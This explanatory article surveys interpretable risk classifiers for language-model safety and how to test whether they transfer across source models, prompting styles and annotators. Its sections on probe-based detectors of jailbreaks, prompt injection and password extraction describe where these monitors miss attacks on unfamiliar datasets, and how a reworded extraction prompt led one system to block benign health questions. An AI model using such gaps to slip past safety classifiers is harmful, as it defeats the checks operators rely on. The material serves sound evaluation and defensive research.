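# Testing whether interpretable risk classifiers hold across models, prompting styles and annotators

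## What interpretable risk classifiers are and what it means for them to hold up

A risk classifier labels a prompt to a language model, the model's response, or the whole exchange as risky or not risky, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Companies use these classifiers to block harmful requests and to stop harmful answers before a user reads them, and researchers use them to measure how often a model produces harmful text. A risk classifier is interpretable if a person can inspect the features and weights, or the rules, that determine its label.

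Most risk classifiers in use do not fit that description. Llama Guard and WildGuard, for instance, are language models trained on large collections of text with safety labels. *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no straightforward way to find out why such a system called a prompt harmful. The same is true of an LLM judge, a language model prompted or fine-tuned to label text. An LLM judge can give a reason with its label, but nothing guarantees that the reason produced the label.

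An interpretable classifier may still fail on text unlike the text its developers had. They fit it to outputs that particular models (the source models) produced in response to particular prompts, and they score it against reference labels from a particular group of people or machines (the annotator pool). A classifier holds up if it stays accurate when the source model, the prompting style (the wording, framing, format, length or number of turns of the prompt) or the annotator pool changes.

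### Kinds of interpretable classifier

The simplest kind is a weighted list of features. The oldest lists use single words as features, while newer ones use short descriptions in plain English, and a language model decides whether each description applies to a text. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 propose ten yes/no features for a task and then mark each text against them. They set the weights with logistic regression, which adds up the weights of the features present and converts the sum into a probability. The resulting lists are easy to read; in the one for sorting news stories, for example, the heaviest feature is whether the text contains sports terminology. The lists were more accurate than the same language model's direct answers on emotions (41.0% correct against 38.7%) and credit risk (69.0%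 against 50.7%), but less accurate on news topics (81.3% against 89.7%). None of these is a safety task, so the results show only that the design can compete. A reader also cannot see why the language model marked a feature as present. Butler and colleagues therefore advise checking the accuracy of the features separately from the accuracy of the final label. They tried only one language model for marking the features.

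Rule-based classifiers use conditions instead of a weighted sum. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) describe four checks on the replies of mental-health chatbots, defined and finalised by two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology. One check requires the reply to include a recognised crisis resource whenever the user is in a crisis or the context is self-harm. The rules use sixteen facts about the exchange, and anyone can recompute a verdict from those facts by hand. The team also tested the rules for consistency on all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. But a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, supplies fifteen of the facts, and the other comes from an exact text match for two American emergency numbers. Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) propose a related design in *ACT*, a decision tree in which a language model answers a yes/no question about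 the text at each branch. They note that the tree's readability depends on the number of questions along a path.

A concept model, or concept bottleneck model, turns a text into values for a set of human concepts and then predicts the label from those values alone. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to hate speech, using plain adjectives as the concepts because people can easily check whether an adjective fits a text. Other versions, which *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) reviews, use concepts that a language model proposes or an algorithm selects. A concept value is often a graded number from a trained network, and it can carry more information than its name suggests. *Chat-CBM* (2025), which deals with image classifiers, uses the term concept leakage for this problem, in which some concept values come to serve as the class label itself. If that happened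 in a risk classifier, a value named "hostile" might track whatever else separated the risky examples from the safe ones in the training data, and the name would mislead anyone who relied on it.

A linear probe is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, applied to a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The model that produces the activations is called the host model, and it need not be the model that wrote the text. Probes rest on the hypothesis that concepts such as harmfulness correspond to directions in the space of activations. A probe's formula is as simple as a weighted list of ten features, but its inputs are often thousands of unnamed numbers. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, as the survey *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) explains, so one can look up any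 weight in a probe without knowing what its input represents. The survey also lists poor generalisation across tasks and datasets as a known weakness of probes.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to give a classifier's inputs names. An SAE is a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once. People then name each feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. A linear classifier on SAE features therefore has a weight for each named feature, although the name is a guess from examples and may not fit the feature's weaker activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studies Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, reports many safety-related features that also influence the model's outputs, but states that none has been shown to be useful for safety. Whether SAE features classify better than the raw activations is a separate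 empirical question. *GAVEL* (2026) takes an approach between probes and rules. It detects elements of a model's behaviour in the activations and combines them with logical rules that people can write and share.

In all of these designs, a person can follow how the inputs combine, but the designs differ in how well a person can check the inputs themselves. When a language model or neural network produces the inputs, part of the classifier stays opaque.

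### SafetyAnalyst, a worked case

SafetyAnalyst, which Li and colleagues built with language models from 2024, is a full-scale example of both parts. To classify a prompt, it has a language model generate a tree of the consequences that would follow if an assistant complied. The tree lists the stakeholders the response might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit each one, and the effects of each action. Each effect is labeled with its likelihood (low, medium or high), its extent (from minor to major) and whether it is immediate. Five large models generated these trees for about 19,000 prompts, and the team used the trees to train two smaller specialist models, one for harms and one for benefits.

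A separate formula turns the tree into a harmfulness score. For each effect it multiplies four numbers:

effect's contribution = action weight × likelihood weight × extent weight × immediacy weight

The score is a sum over the whole tree, with harmful effects counted as positive and beneficial ones as negative, and a prompt that scores above 0 counts as unsafe. The score depends on 28 adjustable numbers: sixteen weights for categories of harmful action (violence, deception, privacy and so on), five for the likelihood and extent of harms, five for the likelihood and extent of benefits, one discount for delayed effects and one for benefits. Li and colleagues fitted these numbers on 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts from WildJailbreak, a synthetic collection, and kept them fixed from then on.

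One example is a prompt that asks how phishing scams work. Its largest harmful effect, damage to the social standing of people at risk of phishing, adds 0.21 to the score, and two financial losses add 0.07 each. Three gains in accurate information contribute −0.13 each. The whole tree totals −0.05, so the prompt narrowly passes. Someone who runs the system for a bank and disagrees with this result can see which weight to raise.

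The fitted weights also provide information about the labels behind them that nobody could read off the parameters of an opaque classifier. Defamation received the highest weight of any action category, unlikely effects counted for almost nothing, and a beneficial effect counted for 7.59% as much as a harmful one. Li and colleagues suggest that the WildJailbreak labels may undervalue the benefits of a helpful answer.

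On six public test sets, SafetyAnalyst averaged an F1 score (a blend of two error measures that come up below) of 81.2, against 71.7 for WildGuard and 81.6 for GPT-4 with a plain instruction. It took about six seconds per prompt, while WildGuard took about a fifth of a second. All these models are old, and the comparison matters less than two findings about the features. When 126 crowd workers rated samples from the trees, they accepted 76.5% of the stakeholders that the specialist models named but only 54.4% of the harmful effects. The paper describes this as broad agreement, which is generous for the harmful effects. And when the team shuffled the likelihood labels, F1 on ordinary prompts from one test set fell from 90.9 to 82.0, whereas shuffling the extent labels lowered it only to 90.7. A tree can therefore be easy to read and still contain entries that are doubtful or that barely affect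 the verdict.

### A toy classifier and four places where transfer fails

A smaller example makes it easier to see what can go wrong. Suppose a classifier for responses has three yes/no features and this rule:

score = −4 + 3 (names a dangerous item) + 2 (gives ordered steps) + 2 (encourages the act)

It flags a response when the score is above 0.

| Response | Names item | Ordered steps | Encourages | Score | Flagged |
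|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered instructions for misusing the item | yes | yes | no | 1 | yes |
| Refusal that names the item and numbers some safe alternatives | yes | yes | no | 1 | yes |
| Instructions for misusing the item in one unbroken paragraph | yes | no | no | −1 | no |
| Encouragement without item or steps | no | no | yes | −2 | no |
| Harmless numbered recipe | no | yes | no | −2 | no |

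The rule misclassifies the refusal. It may still have worked extremely well on the data the developers used to choose its weights, if the source model there refused in one short sentence and used numbered lists only when it complied. Performance can break down in a new setting at any of four places.

One way such a classifier can fail is by missing a feature. If a response uses a slang name for the item and the detector misses it, the score for numbered instructions for misuse drops from 1 to −2 and the response passes. SafetyAnalyst failed this way when a prompt asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies. Its tree did not include the physical harm to the infants, so no choice of weights could have counted it. The clearest measurement of this problem comes from Lyu and colleagues, who revised their rules and also reworded the prompt that the language model uses to extract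 the facts. On 500 prompts from a benchmark of harmless but sensitive health questions, the share of replies the system blocked rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. Because the rules and facts are separate, the team could test each change on its own. The new rules on the old facts changed one outcome in 500, while the old rules on the new facts blocked 74 replies, up from 30 in the original system. The extra blocking therefore came mostly from the reworded extraction prompt, and formal checks on the rules could not have prevented it.

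A classifier can also detect every feature correctly and still fail because a feature no longer goes with risk. The refusal in the table names the item and gives ordered steps, but for this source model, ordered steps are no longer a sign of compliance. Changing the threshold or weights would not help, because the refusal and the harmful instructions have identical features and must receive identical scores. Only a new feature, such as whether the response declines the request, would separate them. This diagnosis depends on how the features are worded. If the developers had defined the ordered-steps feature as "gives ordered steps for causing the harm", marking it present in the refusal would be a detection error. To tell the two failures apart, researchers have to settle their feature definitions before they look at the mistakes.

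The threshold can fail while the ranking stays good. If a source model never uses lists, its harmful responses might name the item and give the method in one paragraph, for a score of −1, while its harmless ones score −4. Every harmful response would outrank every harmless one, yet the classifier would flag none of the harmful ones. A threshold of −2 would catch them all. Scores can also drift this way when the extractor changes. Multiplying the averages that Li and colleagues report gives roughly 148 harmful and 166 beneficial effects in a tree by GPT-4o for a benign prompt, and roughly 46 and 74 in one by Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the same weights and the same cut-off at 0, trees by GPT-4o would probably look more harmful, simply because harms make up a larger share of their effects.

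Finally, the definition of risk in the labels may change while the text and the classifier stay the same. SafetyAnalyst had trouble with a request to explain the concept of self-harm without advocating it, and Li and colleagues attribute such cases to differing safety standards. In the work of Lyu and colleagues, the two clinicians found it unclear whether "harm to self" covers self-injury without suicidal intent. One decided that it does, and adding this decision to the rules changed 42 of 294 verdicts on the final set of facts. Annotators given the same instructions also differ. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people label the same 1,050 prompt-response pairs, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. Annotators follow their own policies when labelling, and researchers can try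 to model these, as with Annotator Policy Models.

Whether a label describes the prompt or the response matters even more than who assigns it. Mishra and colleagues collected answers from seven open-weight models to about 6,000 prompts and had an LLM judge label nearly 42,000 responses. The prompt's label (malicious or not) matched the response's label (harmful or not) in only 50.46% of the pairs, mostly because the models gave safe answers to malicious prompts. Some of the mismatch arises because two of the datasets use "malicious" for attempts to override a model's instructions rather than requests to cause harm. Even so, good results for a prompt classifier such as SafetyAnalyst are not evidence that the same rule would recognise harmful responses.

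All four failures lower accuracy, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. It is often impossible to investigate further with an opaque classifier, but with a readable one, a person can mark the features in the misclassified cases by hand and recompute the scores. If the errors disappear, the feature detector was at fault. If they remain, the weights, the threshold or the labels need checking.

### Measuring performance in a new setting

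Two measures describe how a classifier treats each class of case at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of risky cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. Precision looks from the other end: it is the share of flagged cases that are in fact risky, and it depends on how common risky cases are. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for the proportion of risky cases,

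precision = *s p* / (*s p* + *f* (1 − *p*))

A classifier's precision depends on how common risky responses are, so it can change even when the classifier is equally good at telling risky responses from safe ones. If 20% of 10,000 responses are risky, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 flags 1,800 of the 2,000 risky ones and 400 of the 8,000 safe ones, and its precision is 1,800/2,200, or 82%. If 2% are risky, the same classifier flags 180 of the 200 risky ones and 490 of the 9,800 safe ones, and its precision is 180/670, or 27%.

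Such differences arise in practice when the source model changes. In the data of Mishra and colleagues, the share of harmful responses to the same prompts ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. The classifiers they tested are opaque, but the arithmetic is the same for any kind. The imaginary classifier above would have a precision of about 22% on the Qwen model and 54% on the Gemma model, and someone who looked only at precision would conclude that it transfers badly from one to the other. Precision can also stay the same while the classifier gets worse at catching risky cases. With 20% risky cases, a sensitivity of 0.45 and a false positive rate of 0.025 again give a precision of 82%, but the classifier now misses more than half of the risky cases. Precision still matters to whoever reviews the flagged cases, but a test of transfer should also report sensitivity and the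 false positive rate.

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, has the same defect. It is especially hard to interpret on test sets that contain only unsafe prompts, as most of the sets in SafetyAnalyst's evaluation do. These sets have no safe prompts to flag by mistake, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on sensitivity. On SORRY-Bench, the largest set, the F1 of 75.4 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 60%. SORRY-Bench and AIR-Bench, which also contains only unsafe prompts, supply 88% of the prompts in the overall average of 81.2, so that average contains very little information about false alarms.

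The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen risky case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For the source model that never uses lists, the AUC is 1 but the sensitivity at the original threshold is 0. A high AUC with poor results at the original threshold suggests that the threshold is the problem. The refusal with numbered alternatives lowers the AUC because it gets the same score as harmful instructions. Detection errors and label changes usually lower it too, so a drop in AUC shows that the threshold is not the whole explanation, but not which of the other three causes is responsible.

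A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns a 70% chance of being risky, about 70% are risky. Suppose the toy score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, and half of the cases were risky where the developers fitted it. A score of 1 then means a probability of 73%. If the classifier is used where only 2% of cases are risky, and the features are as common as before among the risky cases and among the safe ones, the correct probability for the same score is about 5%. An operator who still relied on the original probabilities would greatly overestimate the risk of nearly every flagged response. Subtracting 3.9 from every score would restore calibration without changing the ranking or the AUC.

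### Three strengths of transfer claim

The claim that a classifier transfers can mean three things, depending on what the researchers changed for the new setting.

In frozen transfer, the classifier keeps the features, weights and threshold from its original setting. SafetyAnalyst's results on public test sets are an example, since its weights kept the values from the 500 WildJailbreak prompts. If a language model extracts the features, that model, its version and its prompt are part of the classifier and have to stay fixed too. With the reworded prompt, Lyu and colleagues' system blocked more than twice as many replies, even though its rules might count as almost unchanged.

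Recalibrated transfer keeps the classifier's weights fixed but allows a new threshold or a new conversion of scores into probabilities. It is a weaker claim because someone must first label cases from the new setting and keep them out of the test, but it is often still useful. A few hundred labels may be enough to set a new threshold if the classifier still ranks cases well and risky cases are not too rare.

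Under refit transfer, researchers keep the features and learn the weights again. Success shows that the features carry information about risk in both settings, but not that the original rule works in the new one. Li and colleagues fitted the 28 weights separately to trees from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and their own specialist models, and F1 on held-out WildJailbreak prompts was between 87.7 and 91.8. The features therefore work with several extractors, but this experiment does not test whether weights fitted to GPT-4o's trees would work on Gemini's. A linear probe normally has to be refitted when the host model changes, because the activations of two models do not line up number by number. A change of source model does not require a refit, because the same host can process text from any source. Some failures remain even after a refit, as in the toy refusal example.

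A claim of transfer, whatever its strength, has to specify the population of models, styles and annotators it covers, because no study can test them all and the ones it tests may resemble each other. In the data of Mishra and colleagues, 509 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven. Another 43 drew one from all three Gemma models and no others. Three Gemma models are therefore weaker evidence about models in general than three models from separate developers would be. Similar reasoning applies to five rewordings of one prompt template, or to ten annotators who attended the same training session.

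A testable claim might be that the classifier, without any change, keeps a sensitivity of at least 0.85 and a false positive rate below 0.05 across a stated range of conditions. These could be responses to single-turn English prompts from open-weight chat models with 2 to 30 billion parameters, labelled by clinicians who follow a stated guideline. The claim should also specify whether the figures hold for the average model or for every model in the range, since a classifier can do well on average and hardly work on one model.

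## Testing on sources the classifier has never seen

Researchers usually test a classifier with a random split, training it on most of their shuffled examples and testing it on the rest. Five-fold cross-validation uses the data more efficiently by dividing the examples at random into five parts and training five times, each time testing on the part left out. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling such a test set independent. Even if no case appears in both the training and test sets, both come from the same source. A random split can show how a classifier will do on more text of the kind it was trained on. To claim that it works for a new source model, prompting style or annotator pool, researchers need a test in which that model, style or pool is missing from the training data.

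### Why random splits overstate transfer

Collections of safety data often combine datasets that are each entirely malicious or entirely benign. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Max Fomin of the security company Zenity pooled 18 datasets of prompts. One of them, Mosscap, contains only attempts to get a password out of a language model, and another contains only ordinary Enron emails. Every Mosscap prompt in the collection comes with the same instructions to the model, including the same password. A classifier that uses single words as features could label all of these roughly 10,000 prompts correctly by looking for the password. A random split puts most of them in the training data and the rest in the test data, so this rule appears perfect even though it would not detect an attempt to extract any other secret.

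Repeated prompts cause a similar problem when the classifier labels responses. Suppose someone randomly assigns 80% of the responses that Mishra and colleagues collected from seven models to training and the rest to testing. For a given test response, the chance that the other six responses to the same prompt are also in the test set is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000, so the training data almost always contain another response to that prompt. Since some prompts draw harmful responses from several models, a classifier can do well by learning which topics led to harmful responses in training, without detecting what makes a response harmful.

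### Leaving out a whole group

A grouped hold-out prevents this by keeping every example from one group out of training. If the groups are datasets, the procedure is called leave-one-dataset-out, and it has four steps:

1. Set one dataset, *Dᵢ*, aside.
2. Build a classifier on all the other datasets, including any selection of features and settings.
3. Apply it unchanged to *Dᵢ* and record its performance.
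4. Return *Dᵢ* to the collection and repeat with the next dataset, until each has been left out once.

In symbols,

LODO*ᵢ* = *M*(*f*₋ᵢ, *Dᵢ*)

where *f*₋ᵢ is the classifier trained without *Dᵢ* and *M* is a measure such as sensitivity or AUC. Each round is a small test of frozen transfer, because nothing is adjusted to the dataset left out. With *K* datasets, the procedure yields *K* results for *K* different classifiers. None of these is the classifier that a company would deploy, since, as *Developing clinical prediction models* advises for the medical equivalent, researchers should fit the final version on all the data. The results show how well this way of building a classifier copes with a new source. To test the final classifier itself, researchers need a source that none of the earlier work touched.

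The same steps apply to source models, prompting styles and annotator pools. Researchers should hold out closely related sources together, such as the Gemma models or rewordings of one prompt template. For annotators, it is best to use responses that several pools have all labelled. Researchers can then train on some pools' labels and test on another pool's labels for responses that were not in training. If each pool labelled different responses, a drop in accuracy may come from the responses instead of the labels.

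A classifier may work on a new model or a new style but fail when both are new. Researchers can test this by leaving one model and one style out of training. If five source models each answer in four styles, this removes eight of the 20 combinations and keeps twelve for training. The missing model's answers in the missing style test both changes together. Its answers in the other three styles test a new model alone, and the other four models' answers in the missing style test a new style alone. Every test should also use prompts that were left out of training. Suppose sensitivity is 0.90 on new prompts from the twelve training combinations, 0.85 for the new model and 0.84 for the new style. Adding the two losses predicts 0.79 when both are new. A result of 0.60 would mean that the two changes together reduce sensitivity by more than the sum of their separate effects.

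Safe and risky test examples both need to come from new sources. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, a detector trained on graph data, by leaving one family of attacks out of training at a time. On average, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from the missing families, with no false positives. But the benign prompts were split at random, so those used for testing came from the same sources as those used for training. A detector could achieve this result by recognising benign prompts from familiar sources and flagging everything else. The experiment shows that AdvGuard does not depend on a particular attack family, but it does not show how many false alarms AdvGuard would raise on benign prompts from new sources.

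Large public collections make better hold-outs possible. JailbreakDB, which *SoK* (2025) introduces, has 445,752 jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) from 48 sources and 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14. Each prompt has a source label, but the label may refer to a dataset, an attack method or an existing collection, so two sources with different names may share prompts.

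### Keeping information about the held-out group out of training

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the classifier before the test. The most obvious cause is a prompt that appears in both the training and test data. All versions of a prompt, including rewordings, translations and longer conversations that contain it, belong on the same side of the split, along with every model's responses to them.

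Leaving out a dataset does not guarantee that the classifier has never seen its examples, because some examples appear in more than one dataset. Fomin found that 10.5% of the examples in the 18 datasets were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. Fomin writes that this overlap leaks information in ordinary cross-validation and that leave-one-dataset-out testing eliminates the leak. But when one dataset is left out, copies of its examples in the other datasets stay in training, so the test cannot eliminate this leak. Held-out results on the benign datasets may therefore be somewhat too good. Fomin also writes that removing the duplicates would widen the gap between the two kinds of test, which is consistent with this.

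Information can also leak through researchers' choices. If researchers try ten sets of features and report the one that does best on the held-out groups, they have used those groups to build the classifier. They can avoid this by choosing the features with a second hold-out, taken from the training data. *A data-driven interactome of synergistic genes improves network-based cancer outcome prediction* gives an example with 14 cancer studies. The researchers set one study aside for the final score, then chose which pairs of genes to use by leaving out each of the other 13 in turn.

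Fomin's experiment departs from this rule. A linear probe can read a host model's activations at different layers and text positions, and for most of the host models Fomin chose the layer and position by held-out accuracy. The choice matters, since accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across seven combinations. For that host, Fomin reports the final layer, at 81.8%, and describes it as a standard choice, so selection can have added little to the figure. The held-out figures for the other hosts are probably a little too high.

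The threshold should also be set without labels from the held-out source. In Fomin's data, the threshold with the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, and finding the best value for a dataset required labelling part of it. A study that uses held-out labels to set the threshold is therefore testing recalibrated transfer.

Held-out data can also leak into an interpretable classifier through the people who revise its features. If someone studies the classifier's errors on a held-out model's responses and then rewords a feature, those responses have become training data. The reworded feature may be better, but it can only be tested on another unseen model.

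### Reading a table of training and test sources

Leave-one-dataset-out testing gives one result per source. Training on each source separately and testing on every other source gives more detail, with one result for each pair of training and test sources. *Cross-cohort gut microbiome associations with immune checkpoint inhibitor response in advanced melanoma* reports both kinds of result for classifiers that predict how patients respond to a cancer treatment. The table below does the same with invented AUCs for a risk classifier and four source models.

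| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Tested on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| All except the test source | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

On the diagonal, the classifier is trained and tested on separate parts of the same source, which shows what is achievable there. The other cells show transfer between sources. Training on model C gives the best score on the diagonal and the worst scores elsewhere, which suggests that something peculiar to C's responses separates risky from safe ones. Classifiers trained on A, B or C all score poorly in the column for D. The features do carry information about risk in D's responses, since a classifier trained on D scores 0.93 there, but the rules learned from the other models don't capture it. The classifier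 trained on D does reasonably well on the other three models, so transfer in one direction isn't evidence of transfer in the other.

In the bottom row, pooling the other sources helps slightly for A, B and C and hardly at all for D. The average of that row is 0.83, which describes none of the four models well. Each source should contribute the same number of training examples. Otherwise, a row's scores may be low only because its training set was small.

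The best classifier can also differ from one test source to another. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several detectors of prompt injection, the practice of planting instructions in text that a model will process. Some detectors used word counts, some used fine-tuned language models, and some added a readable score for signs such as an attempt to redefine the model's role. The fine-tuned models did best on familiar data and on the main set of unfamiliar data, but the simple word-count detector was unexpectedly competitive on benign prompts written to resemble attacks.

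### The gap between random and held-out tests in *When Benchmarks Lie*

Fomin's collection contains about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information. For the hold-out tests, Fomin merged one very small dataset into Mosscap, which left 17 datasets: six entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six with both classes. The main classifier is a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. Llama generates no responses in this experiment, so the results show how the probe handles new prompt sources but do not test transfer between models that write responses.

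The probe's AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, but fell to 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn and the held-out scores were combined. On three other host models, the AUC fell by 8.0 points (Gemma-3-27B), 15.4 points (Qwen-3.5-4B) and 16.5 points (Qwen-3.5-2B). The AUCs printed for Qwen-3.5-2B, 0.998 and 0.829, actually differ by 16.9 points. All four probes scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so cross-validation alone would not have shown that the two Qwen probes were much worse on new datasets.

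On the six datasets with an official test set, Fomin compared a probe that had trained on the same dataset with one that had not. The second probe was less accurate, by between 1.2 points on SafeGuard and 25.4 points on jayavibhav. On datasets containing only malicious prompts, a probe that had not trained on the dataset flagged 98.9% of the prompts in InjecAgent, 90.8% in AdvBench and only 42.8% in HarmBench. The InjecAgent result depended heavily on the host model, and with Qwen-3.5-2B the probe flagged none of the prompts.

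Fomin's explanation is that the probes partly recognise datasets. A second classifier, trained to name the dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time using SAE features from an earlier layer, and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations that the main probe uses. Guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. This shows that the raw activations contain information about the dataset, but not that the probe uses it. Fomin also looked for individual SAE features whose weights collapse when one dataset is missing. Removing those features barely changed the held-out results, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

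Fomin tested this more directly by finding the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset and removing them before training the probe. If these directions had carried only the dataset's identity, the probe should have transferred better. Overall it transferred slightly worse, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Results on individual datasets changed much more, improving by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset apparently also help identify attacks, so removing them discards both kinds of information.

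That was one of seven attempted fixes.

| Fix | Host model | Change in held-out result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Train a network to detect attacks while making its internal features useless for naming the dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.0 |
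| Weight examples by the inverse square root of that size | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign examples within datasets, or overall | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0, or −0.1 |
| Set 22 dataset-dependent SAE features to zero | Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

These changes appear to be in accuracy, whereas the 8.4-point gap on Llama is in AUC, so one cannot subtract them from that gap. The conclusion still holds, because accuracy falls by an average of 14 points on the six datasets with official test sets, and no fix recovered even one point. But Fomin did not tune the fixes exhaustively and says a better setting for the first may exist.

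### What the gap does not settle

The gap also appears on datasets that contain both classes, so it does not come entirely from single-class datasets, where identifying the dataset gives away the label. Fomin looked at the mixed datasets alone, excluding one that is 95% malicious, and found an average gap of 12.5 points on the remaining five. A probe cannot classify a mixed dataset correctly just by recognising it, so something else about training on a dataset must help on more examples from it.

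A low score on a held-out dataset is hard to explain because datasets differ in several ways at once. HarmBench has its own topics, phrasing and standard for what counts as harmful. Fomin's datasets differ even in the kind of thing to be detected. AdvBench has direct requests for harmful content, while many of the InjecAgent prompts would look like ordinary office work without the planted instruction. The low score could therefore come from unfamiliar topics, an unfamiliar format or a different labelling standard. More varied training data may help with the first two, but more training on the old labels will not teach a classifier a new standard.

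Leaving out whole categories of attack partly shows how much the classifier relies on having similar datasets in training. When Fomin removed AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so much of the earlier success on each had depended on having the other in training. Removing the entire category of jailbreaks, or of injections hidden in documents or tool results, lowered accuracy by a point or less. The datasets within each of those categories had evidently helped each other very little.

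Experiments that change one thing at a time would give firmer answers. Researchers could isolate the effect of format by rewriting the malicious and benign prompts from every dataset into a common layout and repeating the hold-out tests. They could isolate the effect of labelling by having one pool of annotators relabel all the datasets under one guideline. If the gap shrank after relabelling, part of it came from disagreement about what is risky.

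Some of the loss may also come from the threshold. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious inputs scored above 98% on familiar data and lost between 15 and 99 points on unfamiliar data, with accuracy close to zero in some cases. A probe that flagged nothing would still score 50% on a balanced test set, so accuracy near zero suggests that one class dominated the test set and the probe assigned nearly everything to the other. The same thing happened with the InjecAgent prompts that went undetected with Qwen-3.5-2B. Because all of them are malicious, we can't tell from their scores alone whether the probe would still have ranked them above benign prompts. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised the overall F1 in Fomin's main experiment from 0.793 to 0.848, so part of the loss there is recoverable. But on the dataset that is 95% malicious, flagging every prompt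 gives an F1 of about 0.98, so a very low "best" threshold there doesn't show that the probe can separate malicious prompts from benign ones.

The combined AUC can be badly wrong in either direction. In the pooled version of leave-one-dataset-out, classifiers trained on different data usually score the malicious and the benign prompt in each comparison, *f*₋ᵢ for one and *f*₋ⱼ for the other. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018) point out in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* that such classifiers can differ by a constant unrelated to the cases, so one may give higher scores to everything.

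Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show how large the error can become. They trained logistic regression on random features and random labels, leaving out one case at a time. The pooled AUC averaged 0.23, when a correct AUC would be 0.5. Leaving out a positive case makes positives slightly rarer in the training data, so the classifier gives that case a slightly lower score. A left-out negative gets a slightly higher score for the same reason. Leaving out a whole dataset can shift the balance much further than leaving out 100 cases, the most that Austin and colleagues left out at a time. In Fomin's collection, leaving out Mosscap lowers the malicious share of the training data from 47% to 41%, and leaving out an equally large benign dataset raises it to about 52%. Fomin weighted the two classes equally in training, which should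 remove most of this bias. Other differences between the classifiers remain, and nobody has measured how much they contribute to the 8.4 points. The accuracy figures for single datasets don't have this problem, because each comes from one classifier.

Averaging a separate AUC for each dataset would avoid the mixing, but 11 of the 17 datasets have only one class, so they have no AUC. Montoya Perez and colleagues recommend leaving out one positive and one negative case together, so that the same classifier scores both. The same could be done with datasets, by leaving out one malicious and one benign dataset together and computing the AUC between them. Fomin's single-class datasets would give 30 such pairs. Leaving out pairs would also correct the flaw in the AdvGuard test, because the benign source would be as new to the classifier as the attacks.

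### Internal-external cross-validation in clinical research

Medical researchers use the same procedure and call it internal-external cross-validation. Their groups, or clusters, are hospitals, regions or earlier studies. *Measuring the statistical validity of summary meta-analysis and meta-regression results* traces the method to Patrick Royston and colleagues and credits Richard Riley and Thomas Debray with developing it further. Ewout Steyerberg was another early user, but uptake was slow. A 2014 review, *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis*, found that only two of 15 articles that pooled data from several studies had tested their models on different data.

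A later example is a model that predicts which adults with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Its developers used data on 74,944 patients from nine regions of the United Kingdom and left out one region at a time. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region, Collins and colleagues report. The model is much less accurate than Fomin's probe, but its performance hardly varies, so a hospital in a tenth region would have a fair idea of how well it would perform there. However, the regions had far more in common than Fomin's datasets do, because they shared the same disease, outcome and national health system.

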